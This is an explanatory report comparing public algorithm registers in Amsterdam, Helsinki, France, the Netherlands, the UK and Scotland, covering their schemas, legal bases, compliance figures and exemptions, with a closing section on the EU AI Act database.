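# Public algorithm registers after Amsterdam and Helsinki: France, the Netherlands, the UK and Scotland

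## What an algorithm register records, and how cities copied the idea

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government body uses, with a description of each. Anyone can look one up online and learn, for instance, that the city estimates the taxable value of homes by computer, what goes into the estimate and whom to write to about it. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. Registers have since spread in three ways: some cities worked from a shared template, France required publication by national law, and the Netherlands, the UK and Scotland made publication government policy and each set up a central register.

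An entry (in the UK, a record) describes one algorithm. The schema is the set of fields that every entry should include, such as name, purpose and data. American agencies call their registers inventories.

There is less agreement on what counts as an algorithm. Helsinki lists only artificial intelligence, while Rotterdam also lists a calculator that sets the maximum rent of a home using factors such as floor area and energy efficiency. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a definition that covers only decision-making systems with some direct impact on citizens, which would exclude part of what Dutch cities publish. Wray (2022) reported in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* that Martha Norrick, New York City's chief analytics officer, did not want city employees to have to disclose sorting a spreadsheet, although sorting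 is technically an algorithm.

### The first two registers

The first registers listed only a few systems. Helsinki's opened with four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection. Amsterdam's had an automated parking control system, a tool that analyses reports about problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates the probability that a holiday rental is illegal. Saidot, a Finnish company, developed both registers, which gave a short overview of each system followed by details of its data, operating logic and governance. The Next Web (2020) quoted Amsterdam's deputy mayor, Touria Meliani, as saying the city wanted to create "as much understanding about algorithms as possible" and to be open about its own use of them. Pasi Rautio, a service manager in Helsinki, later gave a more defensive reason in Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data?*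 (2023): Finns trust their public sector, and a city could lose that trust if it kept quiet about technology some people fear.

Amsterdam called its register a beta version and said it would eventually contain all the city's algorithms. Two years later, Amsterdam and Helsinki each had seven entries. Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the City of Amsterdam, told Wray that filling the register was "the real hard part", because staff first had to find the algorithms in the city's own systems and then explain them properly. Rautio had the same trouble in Helsinki, where almost 40,000 people work for the city and nobody could say whether the list was complete.

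### A Rotterdam entry, field by field

A register's usefulness to residents depends on its entries. One ordinary example is *Automating groundwater level determination*, Rotterdam's description of its groundwater sensors in the Dutch national Algorithm Register. The register has been open to all Dutch public bodies since December 2022, and Rotterdam last changed the entry on 28 July 2025.

| Field | What Rotterdam entered | What a resident learns |
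|---|---|---|
| Short description | Measurement points around the city increasingly record and transmit groundwater levels automatically | What the system is |
| Publication category | Other algorithms | The city puts it in neither of the weightier categories, "impactful algorithms" and "high-risk AI system" |
| Impact assessment | Blank | Nothing |
| Status and begin date | In use, since February 2024 | The system is running now |
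| Theme and contact | Space and infrastructure; the e-mail address of the city's water desk | Whom to ask |
| Link to source registration | A page on Rotterdam's own register | Where the city keeps its own version |
| Goal and impact | To map groundwater and share the results through a national subsoil database; small direct impact on residents | Why the system exists, and how the city rates its effects |
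| Considerations | The law requires sharing, and water levels matter for climate adaptation | The city's case for using it |
| Human intervention | Every six months someone checks the sensor, then the data from that period | How often a person looks at the results |
| Risk management | Blank | Nothing |
| Legal basis | A link to the act behind the subsoil database | Which law to look up |
| Data | Blank | Nothing, though the next field mentions sensor readings |
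| Technical design | Sensor data yield a water level relative to the Dutch height datum, which then goes to the database | How the result comes about |
| External provider | "BRO management and Geotechnics" | Who else is involved |

Three fields are blank, which matters little for a water sensor, but a blank can mean several things. An impact assessment is a documented check of an algorithm's effects on privacy or fundamental rights, made by the body that uses it. Rotterdam may have decided that this sensor didn't need one, not got round to it, or made one without mentioning it.

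In May 2026 the Municipality of Rotterdam had 22 entries in the national register: seven impactful algorithms, fourteen other algorithms and one high-risk AI system, a category that faces the strictest requirements in the EU AI Act short of a ban. All seven impactful entries list at least one assessment. Nine entries leave the assessment field blank, which matters more for some than for others. Eight of these are "other algorithms", and some are as harmless as the groundwater sensors, but one directs buses with number-plate cameras that look for the cars of residents with unpaid tax. The ninth is the high-risk system, now out of use, which helped choose which benefit recipients the city would re-examine.

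### The Eurocities standard

Rotterdam, which filled in a Dutch government form, had also helped to write a different one, the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, published on 19 January 2023 by Eurocities, a network of European cities. Seven cities (Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia) had worked on it with Amsterdam and Helsinki for about half a year. *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (Wray, 2023) reports that a data expert worked with the cities to test the content. According to Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), the method was to agree first on what a register is for, then on the functions it needs, then on the information those functions require, and finally on the fields.

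The Eurocities standard drew on Amsterdam and Helsinki's working registers and the cities' account of what had gone wrong with them. It divides an entry in a similar way. The 2020 registers had an overview, followed by sections on data, operating logic and governance. The standard has basic information and a description of the use, followed by sections on data, algorithm and oversight, with metadata at the end. Cities can download it as a spreadsheet or a machine-readable file, along with a seven-step guide to starting a register.

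The data fields are the most demanding part. Source data are what an algorithm works on in daily use, such as today's sensor readings or this month's benefit applications. Training data are the past examples from which a machine-learning model derived its rules. The Eurocities standard requires a separate field for training data and has an optional one for any biases in the data and how the city compensates for them. The oversight fields cover how the city monitors performance, when a person can step in and how someone can object. The city also states whether the algorithm describes, diagnoses, predicts or prescribes. A status field has seven stages, from planned to retired, so a city can list a system before switching it on, while residents can still debate it.

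The Dutch publication standard covers these points less fully. Peljto and colleagues compared the two and found no dedicated training-data field in the Dutch schema, only the free-text "data" field that Rotterdam left blank for its groundwater sensors. The Dutch form requires a body to state whether an algorithm is self-learning, but not what it learned from. That omission is harmless for a sensor calculation but serious for a model built on past decisions, because any prejudice in those decisions can carry over into new ones. A city could accurately describe such a model's daily input on the Dutch form without mentioning the old cases. The Dutch standard also allows, but does not require, entries for systems not yet in use.

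The advantage of the Eurocities standard is partly theoretical, though. Every field takes free text, with no sub-fields for details such as the data collection period. Peljto and colleagues also point out that the "required" fields aren't binding, since no city has to use the standard.

### Which cities went on to publish

At the launch, Eurocities expected all the cities involved to start publishing their own registers soon, and Rotterdam did. It had set up an external Algorithm Advisory Board in August 2022 to check whether the city was using algorithms properly. Its innovation officer, Jochem Cooiman, said the aim was transparency towards people inside and outside the administration. He also thought that a register made by one city alone "would not work in the long run".

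Rotterdam's own site held 15 systems by May 2024, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), a survey for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. Ten of the city's 22 entries in the national register were last changed on 18 July 2024, apparently in one batch. Rotterdam has kept its own site alongside the national register. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algoritmeregister Gemeente Rotterdam* (2025) listed the site as active in June 2025, and the groundwater entry in the national register links to it as its source. Rotterdam helped to write the Eurocities standard, but its entries in the national register use the Dutch form.

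In spring 2024, Amsterdam's pioneering city register was down to four systems, while the Dutch national register had 41 entries from Amsterdam. Only two systems appeared in both.

Eindhoven was slower. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found its register, on the city's own publications site, still under construction in May 2024. They gave Barcelona, Brussels, Mannheim and Sofia the same status, which was generous, because their link for each of these four led to the website of the Eurocities standard rather than to anything the city had built. Bologna was not on their list. The revised edition of *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, from late 2024, still listed four registers from the Eurocities project as under construction. On the 2024 evidence, Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Mannheim and Sofia had helped to write the template but had not opened registers, though any of them may have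 done so since.

Barcelona and Brussels had different intentions from the start. The Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023) promised that the model would come into operation that year. Barcelona planned to start with the highest-impact systems, counting residents' perceptions as part of impact. One candidate was a text-analysis tool that supports social workers. It never deals with citizens directly, but it is used in an area that worries people. Brussels had promised much less. Tanguy De Lestre of the region's IT agency told Wray that the next step might be a register and "might be something else".

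A shared template saves a city the work of designing a form, but the obstacles the pioneers had reported to Wray were staff time, deciding what counts as an algorithm, finding the ones already in use, and confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts. A template helps a little with deciding what counts as an algorithm and hardly at all with the rest. Paula Boet Serrano, who ran Barcelona's digital rights projects, noted at the time that everything the cities were doing was voluntary, and suggested that a legal duty for all public bodies might be the logical next step.

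### How many registers there are

The commonly cited figure of 69 active registers worldwide comes from the same May 2024 survey. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena listed 79 registers, of which 69 were active, seven under construction and three offline. To qualify, a list had to be online and give at least the name of each system, the public body using it and its purpose. It did not have to come from a government, so the 69 include lists that universities, campaign groups and private individuals compiled. The largest of the 69 is a Northwestern University collection of 903 systems.

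Two other features inflate the number. The United States accounts for 37 of the 69, mostly because a 2020 executive order required each federal agency to prepare its own inventory, and six of the 37 list no systems. The Netherlands has 14 because many agencies and cities run their own sites alongside the national register. Two of France's four are from one town, Antibes. The number of cities with active registers better shows how far other cities had followed Amsterdam and Helsinki. By May 2024 the survey had found nine, including those two, and four of the nine were Dutch.

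The revised edition raised the totals to 83 listed and 75 active. The four additions were two supranational lists and two from civil society or companies. The number of registers from national bodies stayed at 49 and the number from regional and local bodies at 17, so the increase was not a sign of more governments publishing. Researchers have been slow to pick up even this change, and *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (November 2026) still gives 69.

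*Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (Pénicaud, 2025) surveyed registers and found 34 in the EU alone, which is the figure usually cited. The May 2024 list had 21 active registers in the EU, two of them run by the European Commission. Different people made the two counts for different purposes, so some of the difference may reflect what each chose to include rather than a year's growth.

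Counting countries instead of lists keeps a government with thirty lists from inflating the total. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area of their work. Ten of the 36 kept a central list with voluntary contributions from agencies, and three had made contributing mandatory.

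## How French cities list their algorithms under the 2016 law

France made publication a legal duty four years before Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers. The Digital Republic law (*LOI no 2016-1321 du 7 octobre 2016 pour une République numérique*) gave public bodies at most two years to start publishing.

### What the law requires

Article L. 312-1-3 of the code on relations between the public and the administration requires public bodies to publish online the rules that define the main algorithms they use in their work, when those algorithms are the basis for individual decisions. The article doesn't mention a register, but Etalab, the state's data office, recommends in its guide *Les algorithmes publics* that every body start by compiling and publishing a list of its algorithms, because a body can't publish the rules of its main algorithms until it knows which ones it has.

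An individual decision is one about a named person or organisation, such as whether a child gets a nursery place or a town gets a grant. French lists therefore differ from those in the first section. A points system for nursery places would have to appear, but Rotterdam's groundwater sensors and Helsinki's chatbots would not, because they make no such decisions. Etalab counts even a scoring grid on paper as an algorithm. The word "main" is vaguer. The Assemblée nationale amendment that introduced the duty described it as covering algorithms central to a body's mission, such as the income tax rules.

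The 2016 law and Etalab's guide differ on which small bodies are exempt. The law exempts bodies with fewer staff than a number fixed by decree, which Etalab gives as 50 full-time equivalents. Etalab's guide also exempts local authorities with up to 3,500 inhabitants. In the 2016 text, however, that population limit appears in a neighbouring article on open data, not in the article on algorithms. Webinar slides from Etalab (2020) add to the confusion by joining the two thresholds with "and/or". A village of 3,000 people with 60 full-time employees would have to publish under the text of the law but not under the guide.

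Publication is one of three duties, and the other two have no size threshold.

| Duty | What the body must provide | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Online, the rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions | No penalty |
| Notify | With the decision, a statement of the algorithm's purpose, the right to ask for its rules and how to do so | Since July 2020, a fully automated decision is void |
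| Explain, if the person asks | How far and in what way the algorithm contributed; the data and their sources; the parameters and their weights in that person's case; the operations performed | One month's silence counts as a refusal |

The one-month rule was already in the code, and a prime ministerial decree, *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017*, confirms that it applies to requests for an algorithm's rules. In 2018, Parliament added the penalty for a missing notice, which applies only to decisions made without human intervention. The duties also cover tools that help an official decide, for instance by ranking files for a committee. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's independent rights watchdog, points out that data protection law can also apply.

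Etalab tests its readers on eight real cases. Six fall under the duties, including teachers' transfers, the ranking of applications for social housing and the software that sorts emergency calls to SOS Médecins, a doctors' service. A website that suggests employers to jobseekers does not, because the administration doesn't use it to make decisions. The algorithm that selects taxpayers for fraud checks does feed into decisions, but it is exempt because the law protects the detection and prevention of offences.

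That exception covers some of the systems people have most reason to ask about. Other exceptions protect defence, foreign policy, state security and public safety, and the 2016 law added one for the security of the administration's information systems. The article on open data makes an exception for trade secrets, but the article on algorithms, as parliament passed it, does not. A confidentiality clause in a supplier's contract therefore looks like a poor reason for a French city to withhold an algorithm's rules, though cities elsewhere had described such clauses to Wray as one of their obstacles.

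### From decisions back to algorithms

In summer 2020 Etalab brought together volunteers from the education ministry, the customs department and the cities of Antibes and Lyon to work out what a list should look like. The group met until December, and Etalab issued guidance in February 2021. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*, an account published by an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, the guidance proposes four categories of information on each algorithm:

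- the agency responsible
- the context, and the algorithm's place in the decision process
- the impact of the decision
- the technical workings

The more useful advice was about how to find the algorithms. Asking colleagues directly did not work. Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard's *Open Algorithms* quotes a member of the group whose colleagues replied, "we don't have algorithms, we don't have super-machines". The official then asked whether they had any systematic procedure that turned the data they entered into a result, and whether that result informed an administrative decision. Etalab made this into a method in which officials ask a service what decisions it makes from day to day, then work backwards to see whether any step is algorithmic. Most of the answers come from the staff who handle the cases, not from the IT department.

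Antibes was the first to use the guidance, for an inventory of seven algorithms. The Open Government Partnership's later *When Power is Given to Algorithms* gives the number as eight. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory listing, *Inventaire des algorithmes utilisés par la Ville d'Antibes*, which was modified in March 2026, still gave the inventory's status as "active". That date is not when the city last updated the inventory itself.

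Lyon chose to start with its social affairs departments because they make important decisions about vulnerable people every day. Both of the Partnership's accounts describe this choice, but neither reports a finished list.

Nantes Métropole, the city's metropolitan authority, adopted a data charter in 2019 that promised more openness about algorithms that result in automated individual decisions. Adams describes the website that followed in *Consultation on the public algorithms of Nantes Metropole (France)*. It lists the tools that calculate aid, set fees or produce invoices. These calculations are simple by the standards of the AI debate, but they determine what a household pays.

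One of Nantes's algorithms determines who gets a free or reduced-fare pass for unlimited public transport. *Solidarity based transport pricing at Nantes Métropole*, a case description from IRCAI, an international AI research centre, explains the procedure. A resident applies at the town hall, where an employee collects the supporting documents and enters the details into Deltas, a program that Nantes Métropole wrote itself. The algorithm returns an immediate decision based on household income and family composition. Its code is public.

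If Nantes turns a family down, its letter should mention the algorithm and the family's right to ask for its rules. If the family asks, Nantes must explain whether the program made the decision or only advised on it, which income and household details it used, where those details came from, and how the scale applied to the family. The family could then notice that an employee had entered three children instead of four. The published rules alone would not reveal that mistake, but they would let the family work out the correct result before applying.

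Nantes has since published rules for AI as well. A doctrine drawn up with a group of elected officials came out in March 2024, followed by a guide for staff, Nantes Métropole's *La boussole de l'IA* (2025). One commitment is to monitor AI's effects on employees' working conditions for five years, with the help of staff representatives. An AI tool that only lightens an employee's workload would fall outside the 2016 duty to publish, so documents like these cover uses of AI that a French algorithm list can omit.

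### Why so few bodies comply

Antibes and Nantes are exceptions. In May 2024, more than five years after the deadline, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found only four active registers in France. A public body might have published its rules without making a list that met the researchers' criteria, but the people who worked on the policy also describe poor compliance.

A body that publishes nothing faces no penalty. Soizic Pénicaud, who worked on algorithm transparency at Etalab before turning to research and campaigning, confirmed this under oath to a committee of inquiry on 17 March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026). The law provided a milder form of pressure. People can take a refusal to publish to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (Cada), which gives opinions on access to official documents. Its president must regularly publish the opinions in the applicant's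 favour and what the administration did about each. That can embarrass an agency, but only after somebody complains, and Domagala and colleagues found in 2021 that appeals and information requests about algorithms were rare. Pénicaud asked the committee to consider giving the Cada more resources and powers.

Agencies also had little guidance at first. The Open Government Partnership reported in 2021 that they were struggling to comply, partly because nobody had told them how to take an inventory or what to put in it. This explanation has become less convincing, since Etalab's guidance has been available since February 2021 and a written government answer in the Assemblée nationale listed guides, fact sheets and webinars for local authorities. The state then promised, in its open government plan for 2021–2023, to help ministries build registers. Reviewers cited in the Partnership's *Build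 public algorithm registers* rated the ambition of this promise low. They found "no notable results" from it, although ministries by then had a template and a working group to help them use it.

They still lacked staff time and a reason to spend it on listing algorithms. Domagala and colleagues saw few incentives beyond avoiding a scandal, especially in departments short of resources. Pénicaud told the committee that the reluctance was cultural and that many algorithms could be made public without major problems. Much of this evidence comes from Pénicaud, who co-wrote *Open Algorithms*, worked on the policy at Etalab and now runs a group that campaigns for transparency. But the Partnership's reviewers and the 2024 count support the same conclusion.

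### The Parcoursup ruling

Some agencies refuse outright to publish their algorithms. The best-known dispute concerns Parcoursup, the national platform that has matched applicants with places in higher education since 2018. The state had released the source code of its predecessor, APB, in 2016 as scanned PDF files, which developers had to retype before they could analyse the code. At the March 2026 hearing, Philippe Latombe, a member of the Assemblée nationale, recalled that the administration had refused to publish Parcoursup's algorithm. The Cada had favoured publication, but a court sided with the administration because of the risk from security flaws.

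Latombe argued for caution because someone who knows how a system works may be able to attack it, for instance by "poisoning" a model with bad data, which would harm the people whose cases it handles. Pénicaud replied with the example of the UK, which runs a central repository of public algorithms. She said the British view is that agencies should patch a vulnerable algorithm instead of refusing to publish it.

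Her reply works better for lists than for source code. The duty to publish online covers an algorithm's rules, and an entry that gives its purpose, criteria and weights contains no code to search for flaws. The ruling therefore gives a city no obvious reason to withhold how it allocates nursery places. The 2016 law made source code an official document that people can request, but the same article added the security exception. Patching code before release also requires people who can find and repair the flaws, and an agency that has not managed to list its algorithms may not have such staff.

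### The volunteers' inventory

In November 2024 Pénicaud founded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics with the sociologist Camille Girard-Chanudet and the designer Estelle Hary. It has no funding or paid staff. Seventy volunteers contributed to the 2025 edition of its inventory, which covers 120 systems.

The Observatoire includes any system that fully or partly automates an action or the production of a result, so its scope is much wider than the law's. It covers Parcoursup-style matching and the calculation of benefits, but also software that removes names from court judgments before publication or transcribes archive television. The volunteers gather information from official documents and from what researchers, associations and journalists have already made public, but don't audit the systems themselves. Where they find no information, they record that it is missing.

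Spending is one of the largest gaps in the available information. Pénicaud believed that the volunteers had found budget figures for 14 of the 120 systems. Most of those figures came from reports by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, or from agencies' applications to a state modernisation fund. Sometimes the agency itself may not know the figure. France Travail, the public employment service, could not tell the auditors what it had budgeted for AI in 2023 and 2024. Pénicaud also told the committee that agencies disclose very little about their systems' performance and effects, and that information on contractors and on where the data are stored is often missing.

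The 120 systems are those that outsiders managed to discover, so they are not a representative sample. Pénicaud said that the most critical systems are often the least documented in public. The share with budget figures could well be lower among undiscovered systems. She also did not present the inventory as a substitute for official registers, since documenting the algorithms is the administration's job. By the time of the hearing, no public body had contacted the Observatoire directly for help with documentation.

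## How the Netherlands, the UK and Scotland fill a central register

France required public bodies by law to publish information about their algorithms but left each to decide where. The Dutch, UK and Scottish governments each opened a central register, let public bodies add entries voluntarily, and later required some of them to do so. These requirements are government policy, not law, so compliance depends a lot on who follows up on missing entries.

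### The Dutch promise to parliament

The Dutch register originated in the childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud and demanded repayments that many could not afford. A risk model helped choose which claims officials checked, and it rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risk. Parents could not look up which factors the model used, or even whether it existed. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the national register opened in December 2022.

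In July 2023 the Dutch government promised parliament that the register would be up to date in 2025. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025), a progress letter to parliament, this meant registering at least the high-risk algorithms. Parliament wanted more, and one motion called for new high-risk systems to be registered immediately. Another, by the MP Six Dijkstra, asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms too.

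Ministries sort their algorithms into four categories:

- high-risk AI systems, as the EU AI Act defines them
- impactful algorithms, which affect citizens or organisations
- other algorithms that a body sees some reason to publish
- algorithms that fall under an exception

The Dutch register must include high-risk systems and impactful algorithms, while publishing "other" algorithms is optional. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) gives criminal investigation as an example of an exception. For exceptions, the organisation decides case by case what it can share without harm and keeps an internal record of the algorithm.

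The state secretary called this a duty to register, but no Dutch statute appears to require it. In their letters, the finance, justice and economic affairs ministries base it on promises to parliament, agreements between ministries and parliamentary motions. Each organisation lists and classifies its own algorithms, and the ministries report their progress to parliament every year. The letters mention no penalty for a body that falls behind, but its minister may have to explain the delay to parliament, which is more than French agencies face unless somebody complains.

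### How far the ministries got

The same letters, together with the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), give the position in summer 2025.

| Body | Algorithms it had to publish | Published | Plan for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | 48 | 48 | None needed |
| Tax office | 84 | 35, after merging some | 2025 |
| Benefits office | 26 | 5 | Some in 2025, the others in 2026 |
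| Justice and asylum ministries, with their agencies | 32 | 14 | End of 2025 |
| Institute for mining damage claims | 6 | 4 | End of 2025 |

The benefits office, which pays childcare benefit, had made the least progress of the five. The Ministerie van Financiën attributed this to new algorithms in development and a shortage of staff.

The total number of entries can be misleading. The justice and asylum ministries were obliged to publish 32 algorithms, and the register held 32 of their entries. But 18 of those were for "other" algorithms, which the ministries had published by choice. The register included only three of their ten high-risk systems and 11 of their 22 impactful algorithms.

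These ministries had run a project group since 2023 to help their 40 or so organisations with tasks such as writing entries in plain Dutch, and senior data and IT officials discussed progress every quarter. All the organisations had finished their inventories by July 2025, but the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid reported that documenting each algorithm carefully enough to meet the rules still took time.

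Other agencies struggled to take inventory of their algorithms. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which hands out business subsidies, had four entries in the register before it set up a task force, which identified 38 algorithms. The agency then published nine more entries. The Ministry of Economic Affairs warned that people with the necessary IT skills were scarce and that agencies also needed them to modernise old systems. It gave its organisations until the end of 2025 for high-risk systems and until March 2026 for all impactful algorithms.

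A body's own judgement about impact also determines how much it has to publish. The national statistics office concluded that none of its algorithms belonged in the register, because none directly affects the people concerned. The consumer and markets authority had no high-risk or impactful algorithms, but it planned to publish 10 to 20 of its roughly 50 others to show that it uses data responsibly.

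### What the Dutch totals contain

The deadline seems to have had some effect. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that entries rose by 272 in five months, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,306 in December, but by only 135 in the next five. By 5 June 2026 the register held 1,450 entries from 513 affiliated organisations. Entries had grown by 40% since July 2025 but organisations by only 9%, from 471, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that had already joined.

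Just over half of the entries (757) were for "other" algorithms, 653 were for impactful algorithms and 41 were for high-risk AI systems. The dashboard doesn't count algorithms that should be in the register but aren't, so these totals don't show how complete the register is.

The dashboard also lists all 342 Dutch municipalities. Of these, 195 had published at least one entry, 89 had joined without publishing anything and 58 had not joined. Amsterdam led with 69 entries, up from 41 in spring 2024, followed by Utrecht with 45 and The Hague with 43. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined but published nothing.

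The promises in the letters bind ministries and their agencies but not municipalities, so the 57% of municipalities that took part is a respectable share. Eleven of the twelve provinces had also published. But only six of the 25 safety regions, which run the fire service and disaster response, and two of the 25 regional health services had an entry.

### The UK's template

The UK had its own algorithm scandal in 2020, when an algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who could not sit their exams because of Covid favoured private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, uses the case to show why governments need something like the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the UK published in November 2021. The ATRS consists of a template for entries and a public repository that holds them.

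ArcKit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS)*, the documentation for a tool that drafts entries, explains that an entry has two tiers, a jargon-free summary for the public and technical detail for specialists. The technical tier covers how the developers used each dataset, for instance to train or test the model. The Dutch form has no separate field for this.

Publication was voluntary for two years. On 6 February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. The rule covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, as well as their agencies and other arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or regularly deal with the public. Sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC, went first.

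A tool needs an entry if it is in use or being piloted and either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. The policy's examples show that this depends on how a technology is used, not on the technology itself.

| Technology | Needs an entry | Does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Reading paper applications for a service | Digitising an archive |
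| Chatbot | Answering questions from the public | Internal IT support |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant against a stored photo | Unlocking an official's phone |
| Statistical model | Adding patients to the Covid shielding list | Forecasting demand for a service |
| Language model | Summarising responses to a public consultation | An official's occasional use of Copilot to summarise a meeting |

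Text recognition qualifies in the first case because a tool that misreads some people's handwriting could harm their applications. The test is wider than the French one, which does not cover chatbots, but narrower than Dutch practice. A UK agency could leave out a network of groundwater sensors like Rotterdam's and the general-purpose AI assistants its staff use for office work.

### What UK departments may withhold

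The exemptions follow freedom-of-information law. Officials are to imagine a request under that law for a complete entry on the tool. They should publish whatever they would release, and remove or make vaguer any passages they would black out, for example by describing a type of data without naming the source. They should publish nothing only if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, and the policy treats such cases as rare.

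The policy recommends marking a withheld field "EXEMPT" and giving a reason, such as national security. Unlike the blanks in Rotterdam's entries, such a field shows that the omission is deliberate.

The policy is stricter about the exemption for commercial secrecy, which departments should not apply too broadly. Companies that sell tools for decisions about the public are expected to accept this degree of openness, and departments should tell bidders so before a contract is signed.

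### Enforcement through the budget

UK departments look for their own tools. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog, describes a phased process in which the central team asked each organisation to map everything within the policy's scope. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led data ethics at the Government Digital Service, said in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their entries.

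In February 2025 the government added a financial incentive. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that departments seeking approval for digital spending would have to comply with the ATRS. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to parliament, stated that a team must commit to publishing an entry before it receives funds. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. A team that answers "no" to the ATRS question must explain why but is not automatically rejected, and the question applies only to requests with a high risk rating or the closest level of scrutiny. Murray's answer is a year newer, so practice may have become stricter, or the answer may have simplified the rule.

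In either version, the control applies when a team asks for money. A department that has been running a tool for years, or builds one within its existing budget, may never make such a request.

### How many UK entries there are

The repository started small but has grown quickly. In *Public Sector*, another ministerial answer, Clark (2025) put the total at over 70 in July 2025. It had reached 125 by April 2026, and GOV.UK's technical page *Document type* showed 155 in November 2026.

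The government had also committed to publishing, by the end of 2025, an entry for every tool within scope that departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it did. This is an achievement that the Dutch justice ministry, for example, was still working towards in July 2025. But the commitment did not cover the departments' agencies, which run many frontline services, or any tool that a department had failed to notice.

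Nobody can say how many tools that might be. Murray told parliament in February 2026 that there is no single compulsory mechanism for counting every AI tool in operation across government. Eleven days earlier, when asked whether the government keeps a register of AI systems, Murray had pointed to the ATRS. The two answers are consistent because the ATRS lists what departments have published, not everything they use. Late in 2026 a minister again acknowledged that government does not centrally track the AI models its departments use, and the Cabinet Office was planning a new repository.

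In June 2026 the Dutch register had 694 entries, not counting its "other" algorithms. That was more than four times the UK total five months later. Dutch customs alone had 48 entries in 2025. The UK register is smaller partly because local government there has hardly taken part.

### UK councils

The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends the ATRS to the wider public sector, but councils don't have to use it. Computer Weekly's *Transparency on public sector AI use fosters trust* counted the London borough of Sutton among ten public bodies that had opted in by early 2025. In June 2026 the search filter on the repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed nine councils (Barnet, Bristol, Camden, Dorset, Ealing, Leeds, Sutton, Warwickshire and West Berkshire), as well as the Greater London Authority and the Greater Cambridge Partnership.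 Nine is a rough figure because the filter leaves out some publishers, but England alone has more than 300 councils.

The few local entries include some of the most consequential tools in the repository. *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the repository's public search page, describes a Bristol model that helps safeguarding staff support families with young people at risk of not being in education, work or training. Dorset uses an algorithm to set personal budgets for adults who need care, and wrote its entry with the supplier. Camden's RentSense ranks tenants in arrears so that staff know whom to contact. Other entries cover more modest tools, such as a Barnet chatbot and a tool that decides who qualifies for a larger rubbish bin.

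Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026), researchers at Birkbeck and the charity mySociety, traced how people can find out about councils' AI policies. They described a patchwork, with published data strategies and freedom-of-information requests as the most common routes. Residents of most boroughs therefore have to know what to ask for, a problem a register should solve.

Dutch municipalities were not under the ministries' deadlines either, yet 195 of them had published entries, so a legal duty is clearly not the only thing that gets local bodies to take part. The Dutch register has been open to every kind of public body from the start and accepts even trivial algorithms, so a small town can begin with an easy entry. The UK also accepts entries from outside the compulsory scope, but has concentrated on central departments.

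### Scotland's own register

Scotland opened a separate AI register in March 2023, on the Saidot platform that Amsterdam and Helsinki had used. Registration was voluntary at first, but in March 2024 the Scottish Government announced that it would become compulsory in phases.

Later descriptions differ on whether the register is mandatory. A freedom-of-information reply states that ministers have mandated its use, while an article from 2026 calls it voluntary. Both are probably partly right. Ministers can instruct their own departments and agencies without passing a law, but bodies that the phased rollout has not yet reached can still choose whether to use the register. The announcement was a policy decision and did not by itself create a statutory duty for councils, health boards or universities.

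The UK repository does not seem to fill any gaps in Scotland's register. In June 2026, its filter listed the Welsh Government and Social Care Wales but no Scottish public body.

### The EU database

The EU's AI Act will legally require Dutch and French bodies to register high-risk AI systems in a European database. The company or body that develops such a system must register it, and a public authority that wants to use it must register that use. The authority must also enter summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and, if there is one, its data protection assessment. It may not use a system that the developer has not registered. No national register in this comparison has such a direct sanction.

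Anyone will be able to search most of the database, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that public bodies would have to register.

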